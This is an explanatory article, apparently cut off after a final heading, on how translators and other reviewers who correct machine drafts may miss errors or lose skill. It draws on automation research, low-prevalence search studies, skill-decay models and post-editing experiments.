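# Skill loss in people who correct machine drafts, and what it means for overseeing AI output

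## What post-editors do, and what losing the skill would mean

A post-editor receives a text and a machine translation of it, and corrects the translation so that a client can use it. The idea of post-editing dates from the early 1950s, but the practice became common much later, especially after 2016, when translation systems built on neural networks began to produce far better drafts.

People in other occupations now do similar work. Lawyers check briefs that a language model drafted, programmers review generated code, doctors confirm or reject what software marks on an image, and staff at AI companies judge the answers of their own models. In each case an organisation relies on a reviewer, the person who checks and corrects the draft, to notice the machine's mistakes. But after some years of reviewing instead of producing the work from scratch, that person might stop seeing them. Translation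 is a sensible place to start because translators have corrected machine drafts the longest and researchers have counted the errors they leave in.

### One sentence, corrected

Here is an invented line from a leaflet that comes with a course of tablets:

- Spanish source: *No deje de tomar las pastillas si se siente mejor.*
- Machine draft: *Stop taking the tablets if you feel better.*
- Correction: *Do not stop taking the tablets if you feel better.*

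The Spanish verb phrase *dejar de* means to stop doing something. The draft translates the phrase but omits the "no" before it, so a patient who follows the English ends the treatment early. The English is grammatical and idiomatic, and it is plausible because people do stop taking some medicines once they feel better. A post-editor can therefore find the error only by comparing the draft with the Spanish.

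Translators call this an accuracy error because the draft gets the meaning wrong. A fluency error makes the text read badly, as in "Do not stop taking the tablets if you feel yourself better." Here the meaning survives, and a reader can spot the problem without knowing Spanish. Vieira, Alonso and Bywood (2019) recall in *Introduction*, a short history of post-editing, that early planners of machine translation did not expect post-editors to know the source language at all. Expert translators were scarce, and a job that needed only one language would be easier to fill. A post-editor who didn't know Spanish would correct "feel yourself better" but miss the reversed instruction.

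### What the standard asks for

ISO 18587, a standard that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2017) wrote for translation companies, their clients and post-editors, distinguishes two levels of post-editing by their result. Full post-editing yields "a product comparable to a product obtained by human translation". Light post-editing aims for a text that people can understand, without trying to match a human translation. On the tablet leaflet, a light post-editor would restore the missing negation and leave a clumsy phrase alone, while a full post-editor would fix both. The definition of light post-editing does not by itself require restoring the negation, because the line is easy to understand even with its meaning reversed. That requirement comes from the standard's general description of post-editing, which includes checking accuracy among its purposes.

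Post-editing is related to an older job, revision, in which a reviser checks a finished translation against its source and judges whether it suits the agreed purpose. The two jobs look alike on the screen, but in revision a human translator has already read the source and decided what it means. A post-editor may be the first person to read the source carefully, and possibly the only one. ISO defines the later step of verification as a project manager's confirmation that the job meets its specifications, not as a second reading against the source.

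The standard's requirements for post-editors are correspondingly high. *The impact of Google Neural Machine Translation on Post-editing by student translators* (Yamada, 2019) lists six competences that the standard requires: translation, language and text, research, culture, technology and subject matter. ISO 17100, the standard for human translation, requires the same six of translators. Post-editors must also have general knowledge of the technology and "a basic understanding of common errors that an MT system makes". Yamada doubts that this last item is as simple as it sounds, since different engines make different errors and change quickly. According to Vieira and colleagues, the standard also requires formal translation training, professional experience, or both.

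The committee behind the standard thus assumed that checking a draft requires everything that translating requires, and a little more. Experiments can test this judgement about qualifications. If it is right, translators who lose the ability to translate also lose the ability to check drafts.

ISO 18587 is being revised. According to Crossley's *ISO 18587*, a briefing for the Association of Translation Companies, the revision keeps the light and full levels of post-editing, follows the structure of ISO 17100 more closely, and adds guidance on whether a text suits machine translation. It also emphasizes that only qualified post-editors should do the work. DIN (2026), the German standards body, opened the draft to public comment from September 11 to November 11, 2026. The draft's title refers to "non-human translation output", which is broad enough to include chatbots and other generative AI.

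### How common the work is

Respondents to ELIS Research's *European Language Industry Survey 2025* (2025) included 179 language companies and 654 independent professionals. Companies reported using machine translation in 50% of their projects, up ten percentage points from a year earlier, and independent professionals reported 54%. These figures are self-reported, mostly by freelancers and small European firms, and ELIS Research warns that they reflect market sentiment as well as facts.

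Using machine translation is not quite the same as post-editing, though. Clients had already run 24% of the independents' projects through a machine before handing them over, and in those projects the translator starts from the draft. Separately, 69% of the independents used machine translation on their own initiative, up from 58% in 2024, but a translator who does so may consult the machine for a single phrase and write the rest. Vieira and colleagues describe an ongoing dispute over whether such optional use counts as post-editing, and they prefer a broad definition that includes it. A narrow definition that excludes it is more informative about lost practice, because a person who composes a sentence before looking at the machine's version has still translated the sentence.

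On the narrow definition, post-editing seems to make up about a quarter of translators' work. *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI* (Bowker and Rodrigues, 2026) summarises a 2025 survey from the United Kingdom in which it averaged 23.5% of respondents' work. Almost two-thirds of those respondents put the share below 25%, and close to a fifth put it above half. In a 2022 French survey, 57% of respondents refused post-editing work altogether because they found it dull or badly paid. Bowker and Rodrigues also surveyed members of Quebec's professional association at the end of 2025, and more of them agreed than disagreed that their work was moving from translating toward post-editing.

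So the typical translator in these surveys still translates a lot from scratch. If correcting drafts erodes skill, the effect should appear first in the minority who do little else.

### Counting what gets through

The basic measure of a reviewer's performance is the catch rate, which translation researchers also call the error correction rate:

catch rate = errors corrected ÷ errors present

The number of errors that reach the reader follows from it:

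errors left = errors present × (1 − catch rate)

The two quantities can move in opposite directions. Suppose a post-editor corrects 90% of fluency errors and 50% of accuracy errors. An old engine produces a draft with 30 fluency errors and 10 accuracy errors. The post-editor corrects 27 fluency errors and 5 accuracy errors, or 32 out of 40, so the catch rate is 80% and 8 errors remain. A better engine's draft of the same text has 10 errors of each kind. The post-editor corrects 9 fluency errors and 5 accuracy errors, or 14 out of 20, so the catch rate falls to 70%, but only 6 errors remain.

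The client got a better text. The post-editor's ability did not change, since the same 90% and 50% apply throughout. The catch rate fell because the new engine had removed mostly the easy errors. When students in Yamada's study moved from an older engine to a neural one, their correction rate also fell, and fewer errors remained. A falling catch rate is therefore weak evidence of lost skill unless the errors stay equally hard. One way to keep the difficulty constant is to plant the same known errors in every draft, which researchers call seeding.

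Seeding also helps with the denominator, the number of errors in the draft. In ordinary work nobody knows that number, because nobody records the errors the post-editor missed. A study without planted errors needs a second expert to mark up the raw draft, and that expert can miss errors too. Errors also differ in severity, so Yamada counted only major ones to avoid giving a misplaced comma the same weight as a reversed instruction. The formula ignores mistakes that the reviewer introduces by changing correct text.

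### Four things called deskilling

People use "deskilling" for at least four different problems, and in a finished text all of them look like the same uncorrected mistake.

Automation complacency means checking a machine less closely because it is usually right. The post-editor of the tablet leaflet knows Spanish well and would see the *no* by looking at it, but after two hundred good sentences no longer gives the source column much attention. An experimenter can test for complacency by telling the reviewer that the next batch comes from a poor engine and changing nothing else. If complacency is the problem, the reviewer should catch more of the comparable errors that same afternoon, whereas a lost skill would not return so fast. Eye tracking, which translation researchers already use to study effort, can show more directly that the reviewer is spending less and less time on the source.

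A reviewer can also read the source, feel unsure, and accept the draft's wording. This is automation bias, which means following a machine's suggestion instead of looking for evidence oneself. Removing the suggestion tests for it. If translators render *no deje de tomar* correctly on their own, but comparable translators accept "stop taking" when it appears in a draft, the draft caused the error. Eye tracking can in principle distinguish automation bias from complacency, because the biased reviewer did look at the Spanish, but in practice the line is blurred and writers draw it in different places. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026), a theoretical paper on medical training, uses "automation bias" for over-reliance in general.

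Complacency and bias concern errors that a competent person misses today, whereas skill atrophy is a decline in the person's competence. Tsim and colleagues define deskilling in this strict sense, as regression through disuse, where someone who could once do a task stops practising and gets worse at it. This decline would show in how well the person works without a machine draft. A single poor result is weak evidence, because the person may never have been any better. Convincing evidence would come from testing the same translators without the machine before they took up post-editing and again some years later, on texts of equal difficulty. Even then, a decline could come from age or from less interest in the test, so the evidence would be much stronger if a similar group who kept translating from scratch did not decline.

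Without an earlier measurement of skill, researchers need a fair comparison group, which is hard to assemble in translation. Since 69% of independent translators choose to use machine translation, those who don't are probably unusual in other ways, perhaps in their specialism or the clients they can attract. Departures from the profession also complicate the comparison. Almost one in four independents in the European survey were considering ending their freelance careers, and 29.4% of those who answered the question in Quebec were thinking of leaving the profession because of AI. If the best translators leave first, the average skill of heavy post-editors will drop even if no individual's skill has declined, while the departure of the weakest could hide real skill loss.

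A trainee who has corrected machine drafts from the first week never had the ability that an older colleague might lose, so repeated tests would show no decline and may even show slow improvement. Tsim and colleagues call this "never-skilling". They use "mis-skilling" for a trainee who acquires a flawed competence that passes for real learning. In translation, this might be someone who has absorbed the machine's habitual mistakes as correct usage. Tsim and colleagues also mention a second-year hospital resident whose AI-written note was flawless but who struggled to explain the reasoning behind it. That anecdote fits never-skilling, but it also fits several other explanations. Comparing cohorts at the same stage of training, one taught with the machine and one without, and testing both unaided would settle such a case. Random assignment would be best, since successive intakes of students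 differ for reasons unrelated to AI.

Translation may be heading for this problem regardless of what happens to experienced translators, because beginners need experienced people to teach them. Of the 48 Quebec respondents in a position to supervise student placements, 27.1% were no longer willing to do so because of AI tools, and another 20.8% were less willing than before. That is a small sample, and the surveys also included few of the beginners who are at risk. Translators with two years' experience or less made up 2.2% of the Quebec respondents, and the most junior group made up 3% of the independents whom ELIS Research reached.

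## Why people who check machines might miss errors and lose skill

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described the worry about skill before machine translation was good. It focused on process plants, where operators supervise continuous industrial processes, and included some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers automate a plant because they regard the operator as inefficient and unreliable. They automate what they can and leave the operator the rest, which usually means watching the automatic controls and taking over when they fail. Operators learned to do both by running the plant themselves, and automation takes that practice away.

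An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with a few well-timed adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes the process swing around the target. This sense of timing fades without use, so a veteran who has spent years watching the process may handle the controls like a novice. The operator takes over when the plant is already malfunctioning, and so needs more skill than usual. Overshooting also makes the fault harder to diagnose, because the operator cannot tell whether the swings come from the fault or from clumsy handling.

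People also forget knowledge they don't use, which Bainbridge compared to a school subject that someone passed an exam in and has not thought about since. People learn how a plant behaves only by operating it and seeing what happens, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. The first people to supervise automated plants had once run them by hand, and Bainbridge reported a concern that the new systems were "riding on their skills", which later generations would not have. Tsim and colleagues described the same problem four decades later as never-skilling.

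A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check those decisions. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. The operator cannot follow the calculation at the computer's speed and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable, using the same judgement that the company considered worse than the computer's.

Bainbridge reported no experiment, and only part of the argument applies to translation. A mistranslated sentence does not change while the post-editor thinks about it, and the post-editor can consult the source text. The point about checking does apply, since the faulty English of the tablet leaflet also looked acceptable. The point about practice also applies, and that problem gets worse as machines improve. Frequent alarms keep operators in practice, so Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated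 systems may need the most spending on training.

### Attention to a machine that usually works

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) gave the first experimental evidence that automation makes people check less well. Forty people flew a desktop flight simulation in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored for malfunctions, and they had to notice when the routine missed one. The routine's reliability stayed constant, either high or low, for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine noticed substantially fewer of its failures than those with the variable one.

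This comparison concerned how steady the machine's record was, whereas people usually explain complacency by how good the record is. Participants may have settled on a way of dividing their attention and then stopped revising it. A post-editor who works for months on one engine's output in one subject field is in a similar position.

The effect also appeared only when other tasks competed for the participants' attention. When monitoring was their only task, they noticed failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. Post-editors have to polish the style as well as check the translation, and repairing clumsy English could draw their attention away from the Spanish, just as steering drew the participants' attention away from the malfunctions. This comparison is a guess, because the experiment involved no text.

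Monotony can make people worse at monitoring even when they have no competing task. Bainbridge cited older studies in which highly motivated people could not keep watching for rare events for more than about half an hour. The 1993 sessions lasted only about half an hour, which may be why people did so well when monitoring was their only task. Plants often require operators to keep a log, but Bainbridge noted that people can write numbers down without noticing what they are.

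### Following wrong advice

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether people would also act on an instruction that their own instruments contradicted. They published the experiment in 1999, and Skitka describes it in detail in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target. Meanwhile, they had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a point on a map. Half the students had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to press. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could fail and that the gauges were always right.

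Out of 100 events, the aid gave no instruction on six and a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the first six (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). The aided students also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (about 65%), even though they had accurate gauges in front of them.

Even so, the aid helped overall. On average, the aided students responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events and the others to 83.68. The aided students gave about eleven more correct responses on the 88 events that the aid handled properly and about six fewer on the twelve that it did not. If those rates held at other levels of reliability, an aid would do more good than harm until it failed on roughly one event in five. An organisation can therefore be right to adopt a machine even if its reviewers let about half of the machine's failures through.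 However, this calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious, which is wrong for something like a medicine leaflet.

Students who used the aid thought it was right only about 82% of the time, when it was actually right 94% of the time, so blind faith does not explain the result. Those who felt that the aid relieved them of responsibility made more errors of both kinds. In a further experiment with 144 students, Skitka found no benefit from adding a partner, telling students that they must verify every instruction, or displaying the word "Verify" beside each one. Explaining the two kinds of error beforehand helped only with wrong instructions. Students who heard the explanation followed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 after the ordinary training, but they missed just as many events that the aid failed to report.

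Professionals make these errors too. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes simulator trials in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message, even though the experimenters had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of an engine fire. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots wrote that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

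Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) compared professionals with different amounts of experience. As RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) explains, 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with a suggested grade that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct. Of the other 40, the researchers had made 12 wrong. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* gives the share of mammograms that each group graded correctly:

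| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11 people) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups performed almost the same when the suggestions were right. When the suggestions were wrong, the veterans did more than twice as well as the beginners, though they still failed more than half the time. A hospital that looked only at cases with correct suggestions would therefore underestimate how much experience matters.

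If expertise partly protects reviewers against bad advice, a reviewer who loses expertise will become easier to mislead, and the two problems in this section will make each other worse. The study supports this only indirectly. It had only five very experienced readers, and it compared different people, not the same people before and after they lost skill. It also compared wrong suggestions with right ones rather than with no suggestions, so harder images could explain part of the drop. Confidence may matter as much as ability, because the inexperienced readers were less sure of their own grades.

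### Errors that seldom occur

As a machine improves, its errors become rarer, and rarity alone makes people more likely to miss things. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) first showed this by having people search for a target that was present in either 50% or 1% of displays. People missed 7% of targets when they were common and 30% when they were rare, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Even very small differences in frequency seem to matter. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

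In *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases*, Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe found the same pattern in a hospital. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a breast-screening service's normal work. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half the images showed cancer. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers during normal work and 12% of them in the later session. The two settings also differed in other ways, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. But radiologists who catch a cancer when cancers are common have not lost the ability to recognise it.

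Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell targets from non-targets from the willingness to report them. It starts from two rates. The hit rate H is the share of targets that a person reports, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of empty displays on which the person reports a target anyway. With z standing for the inverse of the normal distribution function:

sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)

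criterion c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means the person tells targets from non-targets better, and a higher c means they want more evidence before reporting a target. Wolfe's miss rates can illustrate the difference if we assume that false alarms start at 7%. With 7% misses, d′ is about 2.95 and c is 0. If misses rise to 30% and d′ stays the same, false alarms must have fallen to about 0.8% and c must have risen to about 0.95. The person can still tell targets from non-targets as well as before, but no longer reports doubtful cases.

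Real data mostly follow this pattern. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report them (by 1.80 standard deviations), but their sensitivity did not reliably change. The 1.80 is probably too high, because smaller studies reported larger effects, a common sign that weak results went unpublished. Radiologists and airport screeners were about as susceptible as novices, so experience doesn't seem to protect people from the effect of rare targets, though it does seem to help them resist wrong suggestions.

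The effect was larger in experiments where people learned after every display whether they had answered correctly. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. Post-editors are seldom told whether they judged a sentence correctly, so the laboratory figures may overstate the effect in their work. Caruso and colleagues also describe classification tasks in which people without feedback did the reverse, counting more things as members of a category as real members became rarer. A post-editor who did this would start correcting sentences that were fine.

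Other researchers put more weight on attention and haste. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls and asked them, after a quarter of the displays, whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, attributed many misses to hasty responses, which people could correct when given the chance. Planted targets might work as a remedy because reluctance, mind wandering and haste are all reversible. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* takes up this idea.

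It is uncertain how far this applies to text. Most of these studies had people look for shapes or objects in pictures, not compare the meaning of two sentences. The experiments on complacency and wrong advice did not use language models. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (Farrag, 2026) cites a study by Zhou and colleagues (2026) that classed 48.8% of programmers' actions as biased when they worked with a language model. Zhou's 15 categories of bias cover much more than accepting the model's mistakes, so the figure cannot be compared with the 65% from the flight simulation.

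### How disuse could wear a skill down

People get worse at skills they stop practicing. A meta-analysis by Winfred Arthur and colleagues (1998) found that the loss grows the longer people go without practice, and that it is greater for mental tasks than physical ones. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026), cockpit automation similarly eroded pilots' ability to diagnose failures and decide what to do next, while leaving their manual skills largely intact.

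Post-editors still read both languages all day, but they give up practice at working out what a source sentence means with no translation in view, and at composing a translation. That practice may matter a good deal, because people remember what they produce better than what they only read. Psychologists call this the generation effect and have shown it mainly for lists of words. A translator who puts *no deje de tomar* into English produces the English wording, while a post-editor who approves a correct draft only reads it.

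Evidence for something similar with language models is weak. Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) had 54 people write essays with a language model, with a search engine, or with no help. In the first session, 83% of those who used the language model could not accurately quote from the essay they had just written. Margondai and colleagues treat the study as suggestive at most, because it is small and critics have published a list of problems with its analysis. It also tested memory of one essay, which is very different from the ability to write another.

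Brooke Macnamara and colleagues (2024) add that people may not notice their skills declining. CourageUs (2025), in *Does Using Artificial Intelligence Assistance Accelerate Skill Decay and Hinder Skill Development*, summarises their argument that AI can improve a professional's performance while the underlying judgement weakens. The radiologists' scores suggest how this could stay hidden. When the machine's suggestions were correct, the most and least experienced groups scored less than three percentage points apart, so a veteran whose skill fell to a beginner's level would notice little change until the machine made a mistake.

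People are also poor judges of how AI affects their work. Farrag recounts a 2025 trial by the research group METR in which 16 experienced programmers expected AI tools to make them 24% faster. The tools made them 19% slower, but afterwards the programmers still believed they had worked faster. They misjudged their speed, which is easier to observe than their skill.

### Skill as a stock that practice fills

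Some researchers have turned the decay argument into mathematics. Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026), in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, imagine a worker with skill *s* and AI assistance *a*, who chooses how much effort *e* to put in. The total input to the task is

x = e + h(s, a)

where h increases with both skill and assistance. Output p(x) rises with input, but by less and less, and each unit of effort has a fixed cost γ. The worker keeps adding effort until another unit would yield less than it costs. This fixes a target for total input.

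In the simplest case, h(s, a) is s + a. Suppose the target is 10 and the worker's skill is 6. Without assistance, the worker supplies 4 units of effort. With 3 units of AI assistance, the worker needs to supply only 1. Output is the same and the job is easier, so up to this point AI does no harm.

Assistance can erode skill when skill depends on effort. Aouad and colleagues model workers who move between skill levels, with effort affecting their chances of moving up or down. More assistance reduces effort, so over time more workers end up at lower skill levels. The paper proves that long-run average output can fall as a result, even though assistance never lowers output at any given skill level. Depending on the details of the model, the shortfall can be arbitrarily large.

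The model also produces something like complacency. Suppose the AI either works or fails, and an upgrade makes it more useful when it works without making it fail less often. Workers respond by putting in less effort, so they have done less of the job themselves when it fails, and under some conditions average output drops. Aouad and colleagues also find that when workers differ in how well they handle unreliable output, those with an early advantage can keep making an effort and improve while the others fall behind. All of these results are proofs that a loss is possible, not estimates of how large or common it is.

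A cruder model, with invented numbers, makes it easier to see what the argument depends on. A translator starts with a skill of 100. Each year a fifth of it fades, and practice restores up to 20 points:

next year's skill = 0.8 × this year's skill + 20 × [u + k × (1 − u)]

Here u is the share of work that the translator does from scratch, and k is how much an hour of correcting is worth as practice, compared with an hour of translating. Someone who translates everything stays at 100. Someone who only corrects drifts toward 100 × k. Suppose also that the translator catches 60% of accuracy errors at full skill, and that the catch rate falls in proportion to skill. After five years of nothing but correcting, the results are:

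| | At the start | Year 5, k = 0.8 | Year 5, k = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | 100 | 87 | 53 |
| Catch rate | 60% | 52% | 32% |
| Errors left from a draft with 10 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 6.8 |
| Errors left from a draft with 5 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 3.4 |

If the engine also improves over those five years, so that a typical draft has 5 errors instead of 10, the client's text gets slightly better even with k at 0.3. It has 3.4 errors instead of 4.0, and nobody has reason to complain. The loss of skill shows when the engine translates a text on an unfamiliar subject and makes 10 errors again. The translator now misses almost 7 of them, compared with 4 five years earlier.

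Most translators are not in this position. A translator whose work was 23.5% post-editing, the British average, would settle at a skill of about 84 if k were 0.3 and about 95 if k were 0.8. The rate at which skill fades and the close link between skill and catch rate are both invented assumptions. But much of the disagreement about deskilling is about how large k is.

### Reasons to expect less harm

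Optimists can argue that k is close to 1 because correcting is itself practice. A post-editor reads the source, notices problems in the draft and writes a better version, and may learn a term or a construction from a good draft. This is a serious objection to comparing post-editors directly with Bainbridge's operators, because post-editors do much more than monitor instruments.

But the value of the practice probably depends on the draft. Post-editors have to retranslate many sentences in a poor draft but do little more than read and approve a good one. If so, k falls as engines improve, just as operators gain little experience in a plant with few alarms. Complacency would lower k further, because a post-editor who stops consulting the source no longer practises comprehension.

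People could also spend the time a machine saves on harder skills. Translators might work on specialist terminology or on passages that engines still translate badly. Margondai and colleagues recommend a shift of this kind, toward specifying and verifying work, but find little sign of it so far in labour-market data. If clients pay less per word and send more words, translators will spend the saved time on more correcting.

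The optimists' best evidence comes from earlier tools. Margondai and colleagues cite two meta-analyses of calculators in schools, covering 79 and 54 studies, which found that calculators improved students' operational and problem-solving skills. They also cite a review of 57 studies with more than 400,000 older adults, which found a lower risk of cognitive impairment among those who used more technology, though healthy people may use more of it. The evidence on satellite navigation is less comforting. Habitual users' spatial memory declined more steeply over three years, although this is also a correlation.

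Students who use calculators still decide what to calculate, whereas a translation engine or a language model composes the whole text. Margondai and colleagues hypothesize that this is one reason generative AI might do more harm than calculators. For reviewers, the difference in reliability matters more. A working calculator almost never gets a sum wrong, so its answers don't need routine checking, and someone who has become worse at long division loses very little. Translation engines do make mistakes, and post-editors are employed to correct them.

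A fading skill need not be a problem in every task. In *A Simple Model for AI-Induced De-skilling*, Chowdhury, Ding and Nwankwo (2025) analyse people who have AI only some of the time. For some tasks the best policy is to use AI whenever it is available, and for others it is never to use it, depending on how often the task comes up, how fast the skill fades and how often the person has access to AI. It is harder to say which policy suits post-editors, because they nearly always have the machine and need the skill even when they have it. James Siderius, Rob Shumsky and Alva Taylor, professors at the Tuck School of Business, study this situation, in which the AI keeps improving and the people working with it may slowly stop paying attention.

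## Experiments on the errors post-editors catch

In 2016 Google launched a neural engine for Google Translate to replace its statistical one, which pieced translations together from phrases. Yamada ran a post-editing experiment with the statistical engine in 2014 and repeated it with the neural one in 2017. Both engines are now obsolete, but the comparison is still useful because the source text stayed the same while the draft improved.

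The text was a 486-word English passage about Steve Jobs from Wikipedia. Students post-edited a Japanese draft of it at home as part of an exam, 43 of them in 2014 and 28 in 2017. None was majoring in translation, and they had spent only two or three class sessions on post-editing. Counting major errors only, the average student did as follows:

| | Statistical draft (2014) | Neural draft (2017) |
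|---|---|---|
| Errors in the draft | 31 | 10 |
| Errors corrected | 24.1 | 6.8 |
| Errors left | 6.9 | 3.2 |
| Catch rate | 77.7% | 68% |

Readers got a better text from the neural engine, with less than half as many major errors. But the average student missed 32% of the major errors in the neural draft, compared with 22% in the statistical draft. At that rate, if the neural engine made 31 major errors in a harder text, the students would leave about ten of them, more than they left in 2014.

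The 2017 students were not necessarily worse at checking. Both groups left the most errors in the same two sentences, and errors in those sentences made up a larger share of the 2017 list because it was shorter.

In one of the two sentences, Apple has failed to deliver a new operating system and "Gil Amelio turned to NeXT Computer". In the neural draft, Amelio moved to NeXT, as if changing employers. The Japanese sounded natural, and the students edited this sentence less than average, but it accounted for 38% of all the errors they left. In the other sentence, Jobs "was credited in Toy Story" as an executive producer, which the engine translated as Jobs becoming a member. The students edited this sentence more than average, but some wrote that Jobs had invested money, which was also wrong.

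The students mostly overlooked the error about Amelio. They noticed the one about *Toy Story* but could not correct it, so telling them to pay more attention would have done little to help. It might not have helped with the Amelio error either, since a student who had learned the wrong meaning of "turned to" would see nothing to correct. Yamada attributes both errors to the students' limited English, not to anything specific to post-editing.

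The students changed less of the neural draft than of the statistical one, but they did not find the work significantly easier. Yamada attributes this to the neural engine making the same kinds of mistakes as the students. Distorted meaning accounted for 42% of the students' errors when they translated from scratch, and it was also the neural engine's most frequent error. The statistical engine left words untranslated and got particles and syntax wrong, which are errors that students notice easily. If Yamada's explanation is right, reviewers are most useful when they and the machine tend to make different mistakes.

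The fall in the catch rate is less certain than the fall in errors left. Two different groups of students edited a single text, and the neural draft had only ten major errors, so each error changed a student's catch rate by ten percentage points. Individual students' rates ranged from 40% to 90%. In the conclusion, Yamada reports no significant difference between the two groups' catch rates.

### What counts as a good catch rate

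Yamada compared the students with a professional standard of 85%, a figure taken from Comparin and Mendes (2017), *Using error annotation to evaluate machine translation and human post-editing*. Comparin and Mendes studied Unbabel, a company that has an online community of translators edit machine drafts. In a set of travel descriptions and customer-service emails translated from English into Italian, they marked 1,104 errors in the drafts and 170 after the first edit, a reduction of 85%. They did not propose this figure as a standard.

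This figure compares the total errors in the drafts and in the edited texts, so it is not quite a catch rate. Any mistakes the editors added would count against them. The annotation software also allowed only one mark per expression, so a serious error could hide a lesser one until an editor fixed the serious one. Comparin and Mendes marked no terminology errors in the drafts and 14 in the edited texts. They counted errors of every severity, whereas the students' 68% covers only major errors.

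Their figures for each kind of error are more useful than the total. Fluency errors fell by 90%, from 848 to 83, and accuracy errors by 77%, from 236 to 55. The editors fixed nearly all the faulty word order, but 37 of 165 wrongly chosen words remained. If an engine made no fluency errors and these editors left the same number of other errors, the overall reduction would be 66% instead of 85%. That is below 77% because the total number of marked errors in the remaining categories (style, terminology and names) rose from 20 to 32.

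### Planted errors and highlighted text

More recent experiments have used professional translators and planted errors, and have tested software meant to help them by highlighting the words most likely to be wrong. In *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), 42 professionals worked on English texts that an open neural engine had translated into Italian or Dutch. Six prepared reference corrections, 24 did the main post-editing task, and 12 judged the results. The texts were medical abstracts and social media posts, totalling almost 9,000 words per post-editor.

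The researchers planted 13 critical errors in the drafts, for example by removing a negation, swapping numbers or changing an acronym. They then divided the 24 post-editors into four groups of six. One group saw plain text. Another saw highlights wherever at least two of three professionals had changed the draft beforehand, which was meant as the best highlighting one could hope for. The third group's highlights showed where the translation engine itself was uncertain, and the fourth group's came from a detector trained on errors that people had marked. The table gives the share of post-editors who corrected some of the planted errors, and the average for all 13:

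| Planted error | No highlights | Professionals' highlights | Engine's uncertainty | Trained detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation removed | 50% | 33% | 33% | 50% |
| Numbers swapped | 17% | 50% | 33% | 67% |
| Verb's meaning reversed | 67% | 83% | 67% | 83% |
| Words added | 100% | 100% | 83% | 50% |
| All 13 errors | 44% | 63% | 60% | 60% |

Without highlights, professionals corrected fewer than half of the errors that mattered most. Sarti and colleagues report that highlighting raised corrections by 16 to 20%, by which they mean percentage points. The groups with highlights therefore corrected roughly 40% more of the planted errors than the group without.

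The removed negation is the same kind of error as the one in the tablet leaflet. Three of the six unaided professionals restored it, and highlighting did not raise that number, even though two of the three methods marked the spot in both languages. With six people in a group, one person changes a figure by 17 percentage points, so single rows of the table are only illustrations. The overall gain is more reliable because each group had 78 chances to correct a planted error (six people times 13 errors).

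The highlights based on the engine's uncertainty covered all 13 planted errors in both languages, but post-editors fixed only 60% of them. The highlights also covered 16% of the Italian text and 20% of the Dutch, so most of them marked text without a planted error. A translator who has checked a dozen highlighted phrases and found nothing wrong has good reason to take the next highlight less seriously.

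Highlights could also make people trust the rest of the text too much. The trained detector missed the added words in both languages, and only three of the six post-editors who relied on it removed them, compared with all six who had no highlights. This would fit the laboratory work on complacency, but the evidence comes from one error and a few people. Some translators, however, said that after noticing the highlights had missed errors, they ignored the highlights and checked each sentence.

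Most of the translators said that highlights had not influenced their editing or helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed. The comparison between groups contradicts this for the planted errors. The translators probably could not have known, since someone who corrects a highlighted error cannot observe whether they would have found it unaided.

The errors that the engine had made by itself make their scepticism look more reasonable. Assessors checked a sample of 148 segments (short stretches of text) from the main task. On average, they found 55 major errors in the Italian draft and 19 after post-editing without highlights. With highlights from the trained detector 28 remained, and with those from the engine's uncertainty 42 remained. Only the professionals' highlights did better than none, leaving 6. In Dutch, only the highlights from the engine's uncertainty did better than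 none. The draft had 39 major errors, and post-editors left 24 without highlights, 18 with the engine's uncertainty, 30 with the trained detector and 32 with the professionals' highlights. No kind of highlighting helped in both languages, and none made the translators consistently faster.

### Professionals correcting a language model

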